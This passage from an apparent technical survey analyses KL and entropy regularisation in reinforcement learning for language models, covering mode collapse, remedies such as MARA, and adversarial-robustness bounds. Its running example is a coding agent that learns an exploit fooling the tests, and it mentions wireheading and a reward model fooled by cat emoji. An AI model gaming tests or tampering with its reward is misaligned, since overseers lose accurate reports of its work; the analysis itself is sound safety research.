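They see the main benefit as separating two possible failures. Designers can aim for the wrong distribution, or training can miss the one they aimed for. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) documents the second failure. A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers, and the result depends on where they put the estimate. The simplest estimate is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities for a sampled answer. Subtracting it from the reward, weighted by the temperature, gives the right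 average update. Some developers instead add it directly to the training loss, where its contribution to the update averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect whatever its weight. In tests on two language models learning mathematics, this version sometimes made training unstable. A popular alternative estimate, also added to the loss, trained stably but does not optimise the stated objective either. The formula π0(a) exp(r(a)/τ) therefore describes the policy that the objective favours, but training with a "KL penalty" may move a model towards a different policy.

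## Why do trained policies still lose their randomness?

At any temperature above zero, an entropy bonus or a KL penalty makes the optimal policy stochastic. Yet language models trained with a KL penalty often give nearly the same answer every time. This is mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few outcomes even though others are as good or nearly as good. One cause is that training can make a policy nearly deterministic even when the optimal policy is a mixture. The other is that at commonly used temperatures, the optimal policy is itself often nearly deterministic.

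### The feedback loop in policy-gradient training

A policy usually stores one number for each action, called a logit, and turns the logits z into probabilities with a softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ).

Policy-gradient training changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the expected return. Raising zᵢ slightly raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pₖ at the rate pᵢpₖ. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

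∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The difference rᵢ − r̄ is the action's advantage. The factor pᵢ appears because the agent learns from the actions it takes, and it takes a common action more often than a rare one.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace mode collapse to this factor. The logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ is zᵢ − zⱼ, so it changes at the rate

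pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − pⱼ(rⱼ − r̄).

A common outcome with a positive advantage gets a large update, which makes it more common and its next update larger.

The coding agent shows the effect when training starts from the cautious reference policy. The initial gradient is 0.0045 for A, 0.171 for B and −0.176 for C. A has the highest reward, but B's logit rises 38 times as fast because the agent takes B much more often. If training follows the exact gradient with a constant step size, the agent first shifts from C to B, and A's share falls to roughly 0.04%. A's share starts to rise once C has almost vanished, but A takes more than a hundred times as long to become dominant as C took to fall to 1%.

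Sinha and colleagues write that the initial probabilities and advantages determine which outcome wins. For this agent, that holds for a long stretch of training but not in the end. When only two outcomes are left, the rate above reduces to 2pᵢpⱼ(rᵢ − rⱼ), so the better one always gains probability, however rare it is.

The feedback loop accounts for more of the lost randomness when several outcomes tie for best. Under the pass-or-fail reward from the second section, A and B earn 1 and C earns 0. A and B then have the same advantage, so B gains on A only because it is more common. By the time C is down to 1%, the odds of B against A have grown from 49:1 to about 480:1. In a less lopsided case, two correct answers start at 30% and 20%, and wrong answers make up the other 50%. By the time the wrong answers are down to 1%, the split between the correct ones has moved from 60:40 to about 83:17.

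### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues' formula does not support their claim that collapse is inevitable under expected return, regardless of exploration, entropy regularisation or the training algorithm. If all outcomes have the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the exact gradient does not change the policy. The loop can favour one tied outcome over another only while a worse outcome still has some probability, and it weakens as that probability falls. Each further hundredfold drop in the share of wrong answers multiplies the odds between two correct answers by at most ten.

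Real training estimates the gradient from sampled actions, and the sampling noise can make a policy lose its randomness even when the exact gradient would not. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, study a model that repeatedly generates answers and trains on them with a reward of 1 for every answer. The average update is zero, but each update makes the answers the model has just produced more likely.

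Suppose an agent takes each of two actions half the time, and training updates on one sampled action with a step size of 1. Whichever action the agent draws, its probability rises to 73%, and entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58. If the agent draws the same action again, its probability rises to 82% and entropy falls to 0.47. If it draws the other action, the first action's probability drops to 39% and entropy rises to 0.67. The repeat is more likely, so average entropy falls from 0.58 after the first draw to 0.52 after the second.

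Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls in this way at every step, provided entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the update (its graph curves downwards). With two actions, entropy is concave only while the likelier action has less than about 82% of the probability, so the theorem covers the start of a collapse better than its end. The theorem also applies when every answer gets a reward of −1, even though this penalises common answers most often and so might be expected to spread the policy out. In their experiments with this reward, entropy fell in rare but sharp drops.

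Subtracting the group's average reward as a baseline removes this noise when all the rewards are equal, because every difference is then zero and the policy does not change. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with real rewards, methods that subtract a baseline consistently slowed the loss of entropy.

A badly estimated baseline can do harm, however. Turner and Einhorn's *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes an agent that completes a sentence with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for 0.5, and uses its latest reward as the baseline. The logit for "wedding" rises whenever it follows "party", because its reward is 0.5 above the baseline, and the logit for "party" falls whenever it follows "wedding". Repeating the same two rewards can therefore push "wedding" up without limit. Turner and Einhorn propose comparing each reward with a running estimate for that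 action, so that the updates stop once the agent can predict the reward. In their example, the policy then settles at about 62% "wedding". A commenter blames the baseline's fixed learning rate instead. Maximising expected return also requires collapse onto "wedding", whichever explanation is right. When Turner and Einhorn tried the modified rule on a small network playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the network kept a mixed strategy, but the results varied between runs and may have been drifting towards equal probabilities.

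A KL penalty changes the objective, and with it the conclusion. The gradient for action i becomes pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where

fᵢ = rᵢ − τ ln(pᵢ/π0(i))

and f̄ is the average of f under the policy. As an action grows more common than it was under the reference policy, its f falls, and training eventually pushes it back. The optimum gives every action in the reference policy's support a positive probability, so collapse is not inevitable. But the factor pᵢ is still there. An action that has almost disappeared gets almost no push, even if the objective favours bringing it back.

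### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, and to treat that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The two factors cancel, and each logit then changes at the rate

rᵢ − pᵢR,

where R is the sum of all the rewards. A common outcome now gets a smaller update than an equally good rare one. If the rewards are non-negative and not all zero, training converges to a policy that takes each outcome in proportion to its reward, pᵢ = rᵢ/R.

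They apply this to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. They estimate an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group, and set a minimum for the estimate so that rare outcomes do not get enormous rewards.

The first experiment compared ordinary GRPO with an entropy bonus to the corrected version on a small grid where two outcomes had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. Ordinary GRPO reached both outcomes early in training, then chose the one with 35 paths almost 100% of the time. The corrected version kept reaching both about equally often.

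They also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose questions have many valid answers, such as all the causal graphs that fit a set of observations. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained model could produce. FlowRL is a rival method that also aims to match a distribution of rewards.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
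| Causal graphs | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Boolean rules | 10% | 11% | 61% |

The gains are large, but they depend on the settings. The 44% for causal graphs is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability. With groups of four answers, the figure was 17.6%, barely above ordinary GRPO. If all the answers in a group differ, as they would for most open-ended questions, every estimated frequency is the same and the correction only rescales the rewards. Sinha and colleagues add that the correction does not carry over directly to methods that learn a separate value estimate.

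Sampling in proportion to reward also reproduces any errors in the reward. With the graded proxy, the corrected coding agent would take the exploit A 48% of the time, the sound repair B 43% and the weak repair C 10%.

### When the best policy is nearly deterministic

Even a perfect learning process would give a nearly deterministic policy if the objective called for one. GX-Chen and colleagues take the KL-regularised solution and compare two outcomes, y₁ and y₂. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

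ln(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = ln(π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/τ.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used penalty weight. At that weight, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward action by exp(100), or about 10⁴³, which is too large for any realistic reference policy to offset.

The coding agent reaches this point gradually. The table adds two temperatures and the entropy to the earlier figures for the cautious reference:

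| Temperature τ | A (exploit) | B (sound) | C (weak) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 65% | 33% | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 0.09% | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 13% | 87% | almost 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.02 | 75% | 25% | almost 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 0.2% | almost 0 | 0.02 |

At τ = 0.001 the odds are about 10⁴¹ to 1 in favour of the exploit, even though under the reference policy they are 49 to 1 in favour of the sound repair.

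*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) converts the weight into the pass rate of the best policy when a verifier only passes or fails each answer. To aim for a 90% pass rate, developers need a weight of 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. Developers who use a weight of 0.001 are in effect aiming for no failures, because the best policy would then have a failure rate below one in 10⁴⁰⁰.

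If two outcomes have the same reward, the best policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. Weakening the penalty therefore never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common correct one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this also holds when developers swap the two policies in the penalty to get KL(π0 ‖ π), which many people expect to preserve more variety.

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the best policy spreads evenly over good answers. Developers choose a threshold for a good answer, and in each batch they pick as an anchor z the good answer that the reference policy finds most likely. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

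r(z) + τ(ln π0(z) − ln π0(y)).

The extra term exactly cancels the reference policy's preference, so all the good answers are equally likely under the new optimum. The rewards of the other answers stay the same.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three kinds of task. In the first, they asked a language model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded any correctly formatted answer. With an ordinary KL penalty, all runs but one collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already gave more often. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often.

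On open-ended questions, models trained with MARA gave an average of 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the direction of the penalty. The untrained model gave 4.0, and models trained with two standard methods gave 3.9 to 4.0. But all the trained models scored below the untrained one on a second measure, variety of meaning.

The third task was to design drug molecules that are likely to bind to a target and that chemists could make. MARA found 6,834 different good molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. MARA's advantage was similar in the other comparisons, and at the stricter quality thresholds it was smaller than the variation between runs. Sinha and colleagues reported larger gains from their own correction on similar chemistry tasks, but their baseline results are so different that the two sets of gains are not comparable.

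### When the best policy is varied but training collapses anyway

In the results with the numbers 1 and 2, both answers had the same reward, so the best policy under the KL penalty would have kept the original model's mixture of the two. Almost every run lost that mixture. The objective alone cannot explain this, so the learning process was probably responsible. Because badly formatted answers earned nothing, the feedback loop among tied outcomes could have contributed, as could sampling noise.

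Dymetman isolates the learning process with a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates three symbols, each chosen from three possibilities. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are valid. Dymetman first restricts the model so that each symbol depends only on the one before. The last symbol then cannot depend directly on the first, so the model cannot represent the ideal policy, which is the reference policy with its invalid sequences removed.

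Training puts 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol when the penalty weight is 0.2, and on just one of them when the weight is 0.1. The entropy falls from about 3.1 to 0.22, although the ideal policy's entropy is about 2.0. The same restricted model could have come much closer to the ideal policy, but only by producing more invalid sequences, and validity matters more than variety when the penalty is weak.

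Dymetman then removes the restriction, so that the model can represent the best policy exactly. Training that starts from the reference policy and follows the exact gradient still collapses when the penalty is weak. Early in training, the gain from validity is so steep that the policy quickly concentrates on a few valid sequences, and the others become very unlikely before the penalty can restore them. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduces the collapse. Lowering the temperature gradually may therefore preserve variety that a low temperature from the start would destroy, although Dymetman did not take the idea beyond this toy model.

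Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, report a related loss of variety in a small network that learns to find paths through a graph. With a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, policy-gradient training is equivalent to ordinary supervised training on the correct paths the model itself produced. The variety of its paths kept shrinking even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. By then every path it produced was correct, so it was training on its own output with equal rewards, which is the situation Huang and colleagues analyse. A KL penalty preserved variety but reduced accuracy somewhat.

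### Entropy loss in language models

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how concentrated the token probabilities of a 3-billion-parameter language model became as it trained on school mathematics problems. Before training, the most likely token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of the positions in the model's answers. After 360 training steps, this was true at 86% of positions.

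They trace part of this loss to a safety feature of the training algorithm. GRPO and the older method it derives from, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limit how far one round of training can move each token's probability. With common settings, a token in a good answer gets no further push once its probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, and a token in a bad answer gets none once its probability falls to 0.8 times its old value.

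The limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token that starts at 99% cannot reach 1.2 times that, while a token that starts at 1% hits the limit at 1.2%. The upper limit therefore mainly holds back rare tokens that led to good results, which lowers entropy. The lower limit mainly stops rare tokens that led to bad results from losing more probability, which raises entropy. Park and colleagues prove this for policies that put most of their probability on one token, as language models usually do. When they compared single training updates with and without each limit, the upper limit had roughly two to three times the effect of the lower one.

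To separate this effect from learning, they trained models on random rewards. Entropy still fell in all three model families they tried, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. Entropy stayed roughly constant in an untrained network whose probabilities were nearly uniform, as their analysis predicts.

Removing the upper limit slowed the loss of randomness. Across four sets of mathematics problems, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while the average accuracy of a single attempt hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Removing the lower limit lowered both figures. This evidence is moderate, because each setting had three runs and the first measure had standard deviations of around 3 points. Other developers had already found by experiment that a higher upper limit helps. Park and colleagues cite DAPO, which raises the limit, and ProRL, which combines a higher limit with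 a KL penalty.

Some loss of entropy does no harm. Huang and colleagues split a model's entropy into three parts when the reward is pass or fail:

H = h(ρ) + ρH₊ + (1 − ρ)H₋,

where ρ is the accuracy, H₊ is the entropy among correct answers, H₋ is the entropy among wrong ones, and h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, which is never more than 0.69. In their experiments, wrong answers were usually several times as varied as correct ones. Suppose H₊ is 20 and H₋ is 60. Raising accuracy from 30% to 70% then lowers the total entropy by 16, even if the model keeps every correct answer it had. A falling entropy curve on its own does not reveal whether the model has lost good answers or merely stopped giving bad ones.

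A conditional KL penalty applies only to changes in the distribution among correct answers. In tests with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, it preserved as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary KL penalty and led to higher accuracy. A model trained with no penalty did best on problems similar to its training data but collapsed on the hardest competition problems.

### Loss of diversity and reward hacking

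All these studies measure a loss of diversity, such as fewer distinct answers or a lower chance that one of many attempts succeeds. None of them tests whether a model that has lost more entropy is also more likely to exploit a flawed reward. Sinha and colleagues mention earlier work that proposes the reverse, that reward hacking is a cause of collapse, but they consider this explanation incomplete.

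The closest thing to a test is GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with open-ended questions, which also scored the answers with a second reward model not used in training. The standard method with the highest training reward, 15.56, scored 1.28 on the second model. The more varied of the two MARA models had a slightly lower training reward, 15.33, but scored 1.60. This might mean that the collapsed model had fitted quirks of its training reward, but the difference is only about twice its standard error. Both models also scored higher than the untrained one on both reward models, so neither shows signs of reward hacking.

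Entropy would also be a poor warning sign of reward hacking. Park and colleagues' models lost entropy even on random rewards, which contain nothing to exploit. In the coding agent's table, the exploit's share grows from 5% to 75% as the temperature drops from 0.1 to 0.02. Entropy rises from 0.21 to 0.56 over the same range, so someone watching only entropy would think the agent was becoming more balanced.

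Remedies for collapse can make a policy safer or less safe, depending on how common the exploit was at the start. Suppose again that A and B both pass the tests and C fails. The table shows how often the agent takes the exploit A under different training methods. The middle column uses the cautious reference policy, and the right-hand column uses a careless one that swaps the probabilities of A and B. The first row shows the result of following the exact gradient until C's probability falls to 1%, and the other rows show the policy each method aims for when its penalty is weak.

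| Method | Reference takes A 1%, B 49% | Reference takes A 49%, B 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return only | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| Ordinary or conditional KL penalty | 2% | 98% |
| MARA or reward divided by probability | 50% | 50% |

MARA and the correction by Sinha and colleagues treat every high-scoring answer as equally worth keeping. They halve the damage when an exploit was already common, but they make the policy regularly use an exploit that the reference policy rarely used. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that more diversity can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward favours them.

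Turner and Einhorn speculate that reducing collapse might make a misspecified reward less harmful, but their own example is not encouraging. Under their modified update, a single kind of rewarded event can change the policy only by a limited amount, so a reward set too high by accident should distort it less. In the example, an agent gets a reward of 10 for eating pizza and 100 for wireheading (tampering with its own reward signal), and it starts out wireheading 99% of the time. Ordinary training pushes that towards 100%, and by their calculation the modified update still leaves it above 99.9%. Another commenter points out that designers want complete collapse when one of the options is injuring a human co-worker.

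## Which reward errors does regularisation guard against?

At a high enough temperature, a KL penalty stops the coding agent from taking the exploit much more often than its reference policy does. More generally, a policy that maximises a regularised objective also maximises the worst-case return when an imagined adversary can alter the reward within certain limits. If the true reward lies within those limits, this worst-case return is a lower bound on the true return. If it lies outside them, only a weaker bound holds, and its size depends on how rare large errors are under the reference policy.

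### The penalty as an opponent

The argument starts from a formula in the section on entropy and KL penalties. The highest value of the KL-regularised objective is τ ln Z, so no policy can exceed it. For any function f of the actions, any policy π and any c above 0, this means

Σ π(a) f(a) − c KL(π ‖ π0) ≤ c ln Σ π0(a) exp(f(a)/c).

Now let the adversary replace the proxy reward r(a) with r(a) − Δ(a). If the altered reward is the true one, Δ(a) is the amount by which the proxy overrates action a. Putting Δ in place of f and τ in place of c, and rearranging, gives

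τ KL(π ‖ π0) ≥ Σ π(a) Δ(a) − τ ln Σ π0(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ).

The two sides are equal when Δ(a) = τ ln(π(a)/π0(a)). The KL penalty is therefore the largest value that the right-hand side can take over all possible alterations. Subtracting it from the expected proxy reward turns the regularised objective into a minimum:

J(π) = min over Δ of { Σ π(a)(r(a) − Δ(a)) + τ ln Σ π0(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) }.

The first term is the policy's return under the altered reward, which the adversary tries to make small. The second is a penalty on the adversary for altering the reward.

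The price can become a hard limit. Adding a constant k to every Δ(a) lowers the first term by k and raises the second by k, so the total stays the same. The adversary therefore loses nothing by choosing the constant that makes the price zero. The regularised objective is then simply the policy's lowest return over all alterations that satisfy

Σ π0(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

The rewards r − Δ that meet this condition form the robust set for a KL penalty. Since the equality holds for every policy, the policy that maximises the regularised objective also has the best worst-case performance over this set.

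The table shows the adversary's best reply to the coding agent trained at τ = 1 with the cautious reference policy:

| Action | Reference policy | Trained policy | Proxy reward | Worst-case change | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exploit) | 1% | 1.5% | 1.0 | −0.39 | 0.61 |
| B (sound) | 49% | 65% | 0.9 | −0.29 | 0.61 |
| C (weak) | 50% | 33% | 0.2 | +0.41 | 0.61 |

The adversary lowers the reward of actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of the others. All three actions end up with the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee described this indifference in 2014, when they worked out the adversarial interpretation for single decisions.

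Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the result to tasks with many steps and to any objective that is a concave function of the occupancy measure. They prove that the maximum of such an objective equals the minimum, over all altered rewards, of the best return under the altered reward plus the adversary's penalty for altering it. With soft actor-critic's entropy term, this penalty grows exponentially. At τ = 1, it is about 1.7 for lowering every reward in a state by 1 and about 147 for lowering them all by 5.

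They also prove that the regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's final reward. Under a KL penalty, however, every action ties under that reward, so "always A" is optimal too. The regularised policy does better than the others only when the adversary can respond to each policy separately. Against such an adversary, the trained policy is guaranteed 0.61 and the reference policy 0.55. "Always B" is guaranteed only 0.19 and "always A" −3.6, because the adversary can concentrate the whole reduction on the one action each takes.

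In a longer task, the limit on the adversary applies in each state separately. In the two-state problem from the second section, with τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the adversary lowers the reward for staying in state 1 from 1 to about 0.60 and raises the reward for moving away from 0.5 to about 1.17. It also makes smaller changes in state 2, so that every policy earns about 6.0 when starting from state 1. Brekelmans and colleagues plotted the same pattern for a grid world with a reward of 5 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for stepping in water. Beside the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards it and raises the rewards for stepping towards the water. When regularisation was weak, the adversary could change the rewards so little that the agent's policy was almost deterministic.

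### What the robust set contains

For any reward in the robust set, the policy's expected return is guaranteed to be at least the value of its regularised objective. For the coding agent at τ = 1, that value is 0.61.

An action's error can be large only if the reference policy seldom takes that action. Each term in the limit is positive, so none can exceed 1, and the overrating of action a must be less than τ ln(1/π0(a)). This table gives the ceilings for the coding agent, along with the guaranteed return of the best policy at each temperature:

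| Temperature τ | Ceiling on overrating of A | Ceiling on overrating of B | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 7.1 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

Increasing the penalty strength τ guards against more reward errors but lowers the guaranteed return towards 0.55, the reference policy's own proxy return.

The actual error on the exploit is 11, so at τ = 1 the true reward is far outside the set, and no temperature can bring it inside. Because the exponential is convex, the limit can hold only if the average overrating under the reference policy is zero or negative. The coding agent's proxy overrates A and is right about the other two actions, so its average overrating is 0.11.

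For a true reward to be in the set, the proxy must underrate some actions to make up for those it overrates. If the proxy overrated A by 4 at τ = 1, it would also have to underrate B and C by at least 0.78 on average. There is no reason to expect designers' mistakes to balance in this way. For example, when an exploit fools the tests, the proxy overrates the exploit, but this does not cause it to underrate the sound repair.

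The worst-case guarantee comes from the penalty, so a deterministic policy can have it too. Brekelmans and colleagues work through an example with two actions, whose rewards are 1.1 and 0.8, and a uniform reference policy. They penalise squared departures from that policy instead of using the KL divergence. When the penalty is fairly weak, the best policy always takes the first action. The adversary can lower that action's reward only to 1.05, so here the guarantee covers just a small change.

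### A bound for errors outside the set

Adding a constant to the true reward doesn't change which policy is best in a single decision, but it can move the reward into the robust set. For the coding agent at τ = 1, the constant is about 6.4. Subtracting it from the guaranteed 0.61 gives a lower bound of −5.8 on the true return, which is correct but useless because the true return is 0.51.

A better bound comes from returning to the first inequality, in which c need not equal the training temperature. With the overrating in place of f, it becomes

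expected overrating under π ≤ c KL(π ‖ π0) + c ln(average of exp(overrating/c) under π0).

The left side is the gap between the policy's proxy return and its true return. The inequality holds for any policy, however the designers trained it, and for any c above 0. They may therefore use whichever c gives the lowest bound. For the trained coding agent, the KL divergence is about 0.058, and the average in the last term is 0.99 + 0.01 × exp(11/c):

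| c | KL term | Term for errors under π0 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 6.40 | 6.45 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.47 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 1.16 | 0.15 | 1.31 |

The actual gap is 11 × 1.5%, or about 0.16. At c = 5 the bound is 0.68, close to the lowest any c can give. This is about four times the actual gap, but it rules out a disaster. A small c lets a rare, large error dominate the average, while a large c heavily penalises any departure from the reference policy.

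The bound is useful only when large errors are rare under the reference policy. An action that the proxy overrates by e adds π0(a) × exp(e/c) to the average, so π0(a) must be well below exp(−e/c) to keep this term small. At c = 5 and e = 11, that threshold is about 11%. The cautious reference policy takes the exploit 1% of the time, but the careless one from the previous section takes it 49% of the time. The agent trained from the careless policy at τ = 1 takes the exploit 68% of the time and has a gap of 7.4, against a bound of 8.3 at c = 5. The KL penalty works as intended here, but it keeps the agent close to a reference policy that is itself bad.

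The bound also doesn't help when the penalty is too weak to keep the agent near its reference. At τ = 0.02, the agent trained from the cautious reference takes the exploit 75% of the time, and its KL divergence rises to 3.1. The best bound is about 8.6, and the actual gap is 8.3.

Designers can estimate the KL divergence from the agent's own answers, because they know the probability each policy gives to each answer. The average of the exponentials is harder to estimate, because it can depend almost entirely on actions that designers never see. If their sample from the cautious reference policy happened to contain no exploit, they would estimate the error term as zero, although at c = 5 it is actually more than half of the bound.

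### Robustness from an entropy bonus

Many agents train with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty towards a chosen policy. In 2019, Eysenbach and Levine interpreted this method as training against an adversary that can replace the reward r(a) with r(a) − ln q(a), where q is any probability distribution over the actions. The adversary lowers the agent's expected reward most by setting q equal to the agent's policy, and the expected reward is then the original expected reward plus the policy's entropy.

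Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, restated the result with an explicit budget ε for the adversary. The adversary may choose any reward r̃ for which log Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)), summed over the steps of a task and averaged over the agent's runs, is at most ε. The theorem assumes that the reward is finite and that the policy gives every action a positive probability. Under these assumptions, the worst-case return over this set is the entropy-regularised objective minus ε. The paper states that the two are equal for some positive ε, but they are equal only when ε is zero. Subtracting ε does not change which policy is best, but the size of ε determines which reward errors the set covers.

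Their worked example is a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. With an entropy bonus at τ = 1, the best policy takes the better action 73% of the time, and the objective is about 2.31. The adversary's best reply gives both actions a reward of 2.31. An agent that always takes the better action has a worst-case return of 2. When they plotted the worst-case return and the entropy-regularised objective for every policy, the curves were identical.

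But the adversary in this example has raised both rewards. It can only raise rewards, because −ln q(a) is never negative, and the original reward is not in the set. The paper's appendix contains a second odd result, that a higher temperature makes the set smaller. Taken literally, this means that more entropy would make an agent less robust.

Brekelmans and colleagues attribute both oddities to a missing reference policy. Including the uniform probabilities 1/n in the limit, as π0 is included above, shifts the whole set down by τ ln n, the constant by which an entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. In the bandit, the adversary then lowers the better action's reward from 2 to 1.62 and raises the other's from 1 to 1.62. The set now contains the original reward and grows with the temperature. In Eysenbach and Levine's terms, the correction amounts to giving the adversary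 a budget of ln n per step instead of zero.

The trained policy is the same under either description, but the correction affects what designers may conclude. For an entropy-regularised coding agent, whose reference policy is uniform, the proxy overrates A by at most ln 3, or about 1.1, within the set at τ = 1.

Eysenbach and Levine also prove a theorem about changes in the environment, such as a heavier load or a slippery floor. Designers must start with a positive reward and train with an entropy bonus on a pessimistic version of it, which is 1/T times the logarithm of the original reward, plus the entropy of the next state, where T is the number of steps. If J̄ is the entropy-regularised objective for the pessimistic reward, the agent's entropy-regularised return on the original reward is at least T exp(J̄) in every environment that an adversary can create within a certain budget. When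 actions and states are discrete, this budget is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a larger set of such environments. A corollary covers altered rewards and environments together and leaves the entropy out of the return.

Computing the pessimistic reward requires knowing how random the environment is in each state, though designers can ignore that term if the randomness is the same in every state. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set differs from the sets in other work on robust control, and that the guarantee might not carry over to those sets.

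### What the experiments tested

Eysenbach and Levine tested robustness to altered rewards on four simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. They compared training with an entropy bonus to ordinary training and to fictitious play, in which an adversary picks a new reward at each update. Agents trained ordinarily and agents trained with the bonus both earned high returns on the original reward. When each agent was scored on its own worst-case reward, only those trained with the bonus did well.

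This confirms the theorem but provides almost no evidence about designers' mistakes. The adversarial rewards came from the theorem's own set, where the worst case is r(s, a) − ln π(a | s). On average, this equals the agent's ordinary reward plus its entropy, so the scores included entropy, which only one of the methods was trained to increase. Eysenbach and Levine's earlier test on five-action bandits (2019) has the same limitation. The entropy-trained agent reached the best possible worst-case reward, but the adversary again chose from the theorem's set.

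The test with a simulated robot that inserts a peg into a hole depends less on the theory. After training, an optimiser searched for the shift in the hole's position that harmed each agent most. With small shifts, both the ordinary agent and the one with an entropy bonus succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the agent with the bonus solved the task, and with larger shifts both failed. The ordinary agent always took the same route to the hole, while the agent with the bonus had learned many routes, some of which still worked after the hole moved.

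The peg test changed the position of the hole but not the reward. An agent that has learned several ways to reach the right goal can cope when one of them fails. If the reward is misspecified, all the ways it has learned may lead to the wrong goal, so the coding agent would be no safer if it learned several ways to fool the tests.

The amount of entropy mattered in the other experiments too. In one, a simulated robot arm pushed a puck towards a target, and the researchers knocked the puck aside after 20 steps. All the agents did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest entropy weight coped with large disturbances. In another, the researchers changed the masses of simulated robots after training. With a large entropy weight, the simple method did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness. Eysenbach and Levine stress that only relatively large entropy weights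 gave robustness. This matters because the KL weights commonly used for language models are small.

Designers who can list the rewards they are worried about could tailor the guarantee to that list. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any set of rewards there is a single reward for which entropy-regularised training gives a policy with the best worst-case return over the set. The proof sets that reward to the logarithm of that policy's probabilities, so designers would already need to know the policy. A practical version searches for a pessimistic reward that keeps every reward on the list within the robust set. On ten bandit problems with five actions and five possible rewards each, this method reached 91% of the best worst-case return, compared with 60% for choosing uniformly at random and 56% for training on the lowest of the five rewards for each action. Like the minimax-regret methods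 described earlier, the approach guards only against errors on the list.

### Low average error can still mean high regret

Developers who learn a reward function from data usually measure its average error on data like the training set. Lukas (2025), summarising joint work with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, explains when a small average error limits the harm from optimising the learned reward.

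They call a data distribution safe if every learned reward with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. The error is a fraction of the range of the true reward, and regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For a policy that simply maximises the learned reward, any distribution that covers every state and action is safe if ε is small enough. It is enough that

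ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (lowest probability in the data) × L,

and this condition is at most a factor of √2 stricter than necessary.

The condition is very hard to meet because it depends on the lowest probability. In the bug-fixing example, with data from the cautious reference policy, the lowest probability is 1%. The condition then guarantees that the greedy policy isn't the worst one only if the average error is below about 0.7% of the range. The proxy's average error is 1.0%, and the greedy policy is the worst possible. For a language model, the lowest probability over all prompts and answers is too small for the condition to be useful.

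However, a data distribution is unsafe if some bad policy uses only states and actions that together make up less than ε of the data. A learned reward can then be right everywhere else and give that policy a huge reward, with hardly any effect on the average error. In one example, a chatbot's reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers, but not those with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no states and actions in common, no data distribution is safe, because none can give enough probability to all of them.

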